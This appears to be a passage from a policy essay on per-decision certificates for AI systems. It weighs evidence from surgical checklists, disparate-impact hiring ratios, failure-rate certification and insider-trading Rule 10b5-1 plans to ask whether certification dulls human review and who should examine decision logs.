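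There is little direct evidence that certificates free attention in this way. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions, which suggests that information about an AI system can sometimes improve people's judgement. But people may take a pass mark only as a sign that they can stop thinking, whereas an explanation gives them something to consider. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. A hospital could similarly ask pharmacists to record their view on the dose before the screen shows the certificate.

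### An experiment on decision certificates

No published experiment appears to have tested how certificates for individual AI decisions affect the search for uncovered harm. A direct test could ask working pharmacists to review 200 simulated prescriptions each, ten of them with a dose that the patient's kidneys can't clear. The researchers would randomly assign each pharmacist to see one of the following:

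- no certificate;
- a mark showing that the prescription passed;
- the mark with a list of the five rules;
- the mark, the list and the words "dose not checked".

The pharmacists would all review the same prescriptions. Dangerous doses would be as common among prescriptions that passed as among the rest, so a pass would give no reason to skip dose review. They would also all get the same instructions about time and legal responsibility, so that effort and liability would not affect the comparison. The main outcome would be the share of dangerous doses caught. The researchers would also count false alarms and record whether pharmacists opened the kidney results.

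Suppose pharmacists without certificates catch 70% of the dangerous doses, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. If every decision were independent, the number of dangerous doses needed in each group would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

Some pharmacists are more careful than others, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten by different people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's decisions, the number of decisions needed in each group rises to about 670, or roughly 70 pharmacists making ten each. An experiment with 280 pharmacists would be expensive but feasible.

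If the pass mark lowered the catch rate, that would be direct evidence that certificates make people less attentive. Comparing the last two groups would show whether naming the gap helps. The researchers could test whether certificates free up attention by repeating the experiment and letting only some pharmacists keep the time that certificates save.

People who know that researchers are watching may take more care, and one session can't show how they behave after months of reliable service. A hospital could address both problems by hiding the certificates from a random half of its pharmacists during ordinary work. It would add simulated prescriptions containing errors to the queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, and compare how often each group catches the errors over six months.

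## Does certifying each decision, rather than the whole system, change the effect?

A reviewer who gave every certified decision full attention could still miss harms that show up only when someone compares many decisions. Someone who tests the whole system can look for them, but the result may be out of date as soon as the vendor changes the system.

### Harms that no single certificate shows

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to choose which job applicants to interview. The approved rule is to invite everyone who has worked without a break for the past two years. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The system follows the rule and issues a valid certificate for each of the 2,000 decisions. It invites 600 people from group A and 360 from group B, perhaps because more people in group B have taken time off to look after relatives.

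Group B's invitation rate is 0.6 times group A's. US employment guidance treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign that a selection method may discriminate, and group B would have needed 480 invitations to reach four-fifths. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, since the rule may be necessary for the job. But it is a good reason to investigate, and none of the 2,000 certificates shows a fault.

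A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only about 35 applicants from each group, a gap of 24 percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual test. The employer could therefore find the problem early, but only if it counted outcomes by race. The log of a system designed to ignore race may not record it, and a proof that hides applicants' data to protect their privacy also hides the pattern. The employer would have to collect the information separately and match it to the decisions.

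Engineers can turn some harms of this kind into rules for single decisions. If a bank's AI agent may send up to $250 at a time, 50 payments of $200 can take $10,000 from an account without breaking the rule, but a limit on the day's total would stop them. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub could probably support such a limit, because the signed receipt from one action can be a condition for the next. The hiring ratio is harder to fix this way, because keeping it above four-fifths would sometimes mean accepting or rejecting people based on their group, which US law generally forbids. The employer would do better to change the rule, for example by counting total experience instead, but it has to notice the pattern first.

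Legal protection for each certified decision could make this worse. The employer could argue that a pattern made up entirely of protected decisions must be protected too. If courts agreed, checking the ratio would save the employer nothing in damages, so the legal part of *b* would fall to zero for this harm. A statute could prevent this by limiting the protection to claims about a single decision.

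### Certifying how often a system fails

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying the whole system instead of each decision. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. The developer then takes a sample of cases, makes many small random changes to each, and records how confident the system becomes in its strongest wrong answer. A statistical method uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often such a change would cause an error. The developer averages these estimates and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total does not exceed the limit.

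The number of cases needed depends on the size of the margin. By the inequality that Levy and Perl use, it is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where *t* is the margin and *α* is the accepted chance that the true rate lies above the resulting bound. A margin of one percentage point with *α* at 1% takes about 23,000 cases, which is feasible. Levy and Perl's own example is an automatic braking system with a limit borrowed from aviation, one failure in a billion hours. A margin of one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no results from a real braking system, so it doesn't show that anyone could certify such a low rate.

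The method also measures less than its name suggests, because it tests only how easily a small disturbance makes the system go wrong on cases it already gets right. If a dosing system always ignored kidney function, the patients it overdosed would not count towards the score. Levy and Perl say the method does not address fairness either, so it would not detect the employer's ratio of 0.6.

A test that counted every dangerous dose would be better, but an average can still hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose a system prescribes for 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have failing kidneys. It gives a dangerous dose to 80 of those 200 and to nobody else. Its overall failure rate is 0.8%, so it passes a limit of 1% even though it endangers 40% of the patients with failing kidneys. A separate limit for these patients would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to set one.

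Levy and Perl write that a certificate is "only as meaningful as the threshold it certifies against". They want the authority to set the threshold publicly, by a process it can defend to the people affected, and they say that no major jurisdiction has yet done this. A vendor that set its own threshold could choose one its system already met. They also expect that courts might come to use certified failure rates as a benchmark, which would leave a hospital with a rate of 0.8% little legal reason to reduce it further.

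In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluating a model once from checking it whenever it operates. They say researchers have yet to establish when guarantees about a system's parts extend to the whole. A deployer may therefore need certificates for both the whole system and each decision.

Certifying each decision also gives a deployer different reasons to take care than certifying the whole system. Nursing homes brought in extra staff around inspections, and a vendor could likewise prepare for a scheduled test of its system. If every decision is checked, there is no time between checks when the deployer can neglect the certified constraints. But a failed check removes protection only for that decision, and a decision never fails because of a harm the certificate doesn't cover. Withdrawing a system certificate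 after a serious incident, as Saparning's scheme allows, would end any protection for every later decision. Nobody appears to have compared the two arrangements in practice.

### Does constant sign-off become routine?

If people have to sign off every decision, they may start signing without checking. Surgical checklists provide some evidence, because a team completes one for each operation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, split between checks before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

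*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports early results from eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals may explain part of the change. But the checklist was also meant to make teams communicate better, which could help with dangers it doesn't list.

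A much larger study in Ontario did not find the same benefit. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists. The hospitals reported using them in nearly every operation, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results could still be consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving reported in 2009. The Ontario patients also started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement.

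Other results are mixed too, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall infections (3.13% to 2.96%) and deaths barely changed.

One possible reason is that teams record checks they haven't made. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the records of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with video of the same operations. The hospital used its own 28-item version of the checklist, which a nurse ticked off on a screen.

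| Stage | Items completed, according to the record | Items completed, according to the video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before leaving the room | 92% | 57% |
| All three | 89% | 47% |

On average, only 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing for the checklist. The video figures may be too low, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so silent checks counted as missed. But staff knew about the cameras, which probably made them more careful than usual. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar gap. Hospitals there reported that checklists were standard practice, but 854 observations from ten hospitals showed that teams often did not follow them fully.

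These two studies show that a completed record can be a poor guide to what people did. They don't show that repetition was the cause, since neither followed the same teams from their first checklist. Some teams may have treated the checklist as a formality from the start.

The analogy is weak for facts that a program checks for itself, such as a patient's age, because nobody has to tick a box. It is much closer when a rule requires human approval. In Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, an AI agent may release new software only if at least two reviewers have approved it and no review comments remain unresolved. The hub can verify both approvals but not whether either reviewer read the code. A hospital that added "a pharmacist reviewed the dose" to its five rules would have the same problem. It could instead require the pharmacist to enter the kidney result and the dose they had calculated, and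 have the program compare both with the patient's record. This would make it harder for the pharmacist to approve a dose without reviewing it, but each approval would take longer.

### A legal defence for individual trades

US law has protected individual transactions in a similar way since 2000. Company executives may not trade their company's shares while they have important information that the public doesn't. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b5-1, an executive without such information can adopt a written plan for future trades. The plan then provides a defence for each trade made under it, even if the executive learns such information before the trade.

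In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Quinn and Tayan studied 20,595 of these plans, which covered $105 billion of share sales between 2016 and 2020. When the first sale came within 30 days of adopting the plan, the shares underperformed their industry by 2.5% over the next six months. After a wait of 30 to 60 days, they underperformed by 1.5%, and after a longer wait the pattern disappeared. Some executives seem to have adopted plans when they already knew bad news was coming.

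Those executives broke the rule's main condition, so their plans were like defective certificates. Others could exploit gaps in the rule, which let them cancel a plan at any time, even after learning of good news that would raise the share price. In *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that chief executives appeared to profit from selective cancellations and could also get round the rule through their influence over the company's financial reporting. Both correspond to uncovered harms under a certificate.

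None of this shows that the defence made executives behave worse overall. Fich and colleagues also found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them, as Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) note in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*. But executives who choose to adopt a plan may differ from those who don't, so we can't tell from this comparison what effect the defence had.

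The SEC tightened the rule in *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (December 2022). Executives must now wait at least 90 days before the first sale, can't run overlapping plans, and may use only one single-trade plan a year. They must certify that they have no inside information, and must act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts. Companies must disclose when executives adopt or cancel plans.

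Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales from 2021 to 2024. The share of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, and many sales moved to just after 90 days. Executives became less likely to sell under a plan shortly before disappointing earnings, and prices fell less after plan sales. A similar change appeared on the day of the sale, before investors knew about the sale, which suggests that the smaller price falls were not simply due to investors trusting plan sales more.

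Executives still exploited inside information to some extent. Those who had often sold soon after adopting a plan reduced their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did, but they continued to make well-timed sales outside plans. Share prices also tended to rise after an executive cancelled a plan. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether this pattern had become less common, because few companies had disclosed cancellations before.

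Decision certificates closely resemble this defence in form, since the defence applies to each trade. The motives differ, because an executive profits directly from trading on secret information, while a hospital gains only what it saves by taking less care. When an executive cancels a sale, there is no trade to examine. An AI log could have a similar gap, since a log of certified prescriptions contains nothing about a patient for whom the AI agent never requested a drug.

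### What a log shows that a deployer could have known

The insider-trading research also supports certifying each decision. A single sale followed by a 2.5% fall doesn't prove that an executive used inside information, because share prices often move that much. Larcker and colleagues could see the pattern only because they had the dates of thousands of plans and sales. Those dates were hard to get because almost all executives reported them on paper forms, which the SEC destroyed after 90 days. A searchable log of AI decisions would make this kind of research much easier.

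A log also makes it harder for a deployer to claim ignorance. Suppose the employer's 2,000 applicants arrived steadily over ten months, 100 a month from each group. The gap would have become statistically significant in the second week. If a rejected applicant sued a year later, the employer would have to explain why nobody had compared the two groups' results.

However, a log shows only what the employer could have known. That may be enough to support a claim of carelessness, but not a claim under a law that punishes only deliberate or knowing violations. Deployers might also log as little as possible to avoid creating such evidence, just as a hospital might avoid studying its near misses. Rules on what to record and how long to keep it would limit this. A careful employer could use the log to prove that it had checked the ratio every month and changed the rule when the gap appeared.

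Decision certificates have another advantage: their evidence expires. A system certificate issued in January cannot reflect a licence that lapsed in June, whereas Salfeld-Nebgen's hub requires fresh evidence for each decision. Levy and Perl require a new test only after a significant change to the system or its use. But only the facts expire in Salfeld-Nebgen's design, so the hub could go on applying the same five rules for years after doctors had learned that the rules missed a common danger.

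### Who looks across the log, and who changes the rules

Salfeld-Nebgen's design makes no one responsible for comparing the decisions in the log, so a hospital could have a perfect log that nobody reads.

Even a hospital that read its log might see too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose it treats 25 patients with failing kidneys a year, and the system gives 4% of them a dangerous dose. The hospital would see about one case a year and might put it down to bad luck. A vendor with 1,000 such hospitals could see about 1,000 cases a year, but it has less reason to look, because whatever it finds could become evidence against it. A regulator or an insurer would have more reason to look, but it would need logs from many hospitals and records of what happened to the patients.

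People who find a pattern also need a way to get the rules changed. Researchers had reported suspicious trading under Rule 10b5-1 plans by 2009, but the SEC did not tighten the rule until 2022. In 13 years, an AI system could repeat a mistake many thousands of times. Incident reports and an expiry date on the protection could shorten such a delay, especially if deployers also had to send their logs to the regulator.

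The regulator could test a new rule on past decisions before adopting it. For example, it could apply a proposed kidney rule to last year's prescriptions and count how many the rule would have stopped, including safe ones. That would work only if the hospitals had kept the kidney results with their logs, which none of the five current rules requires.
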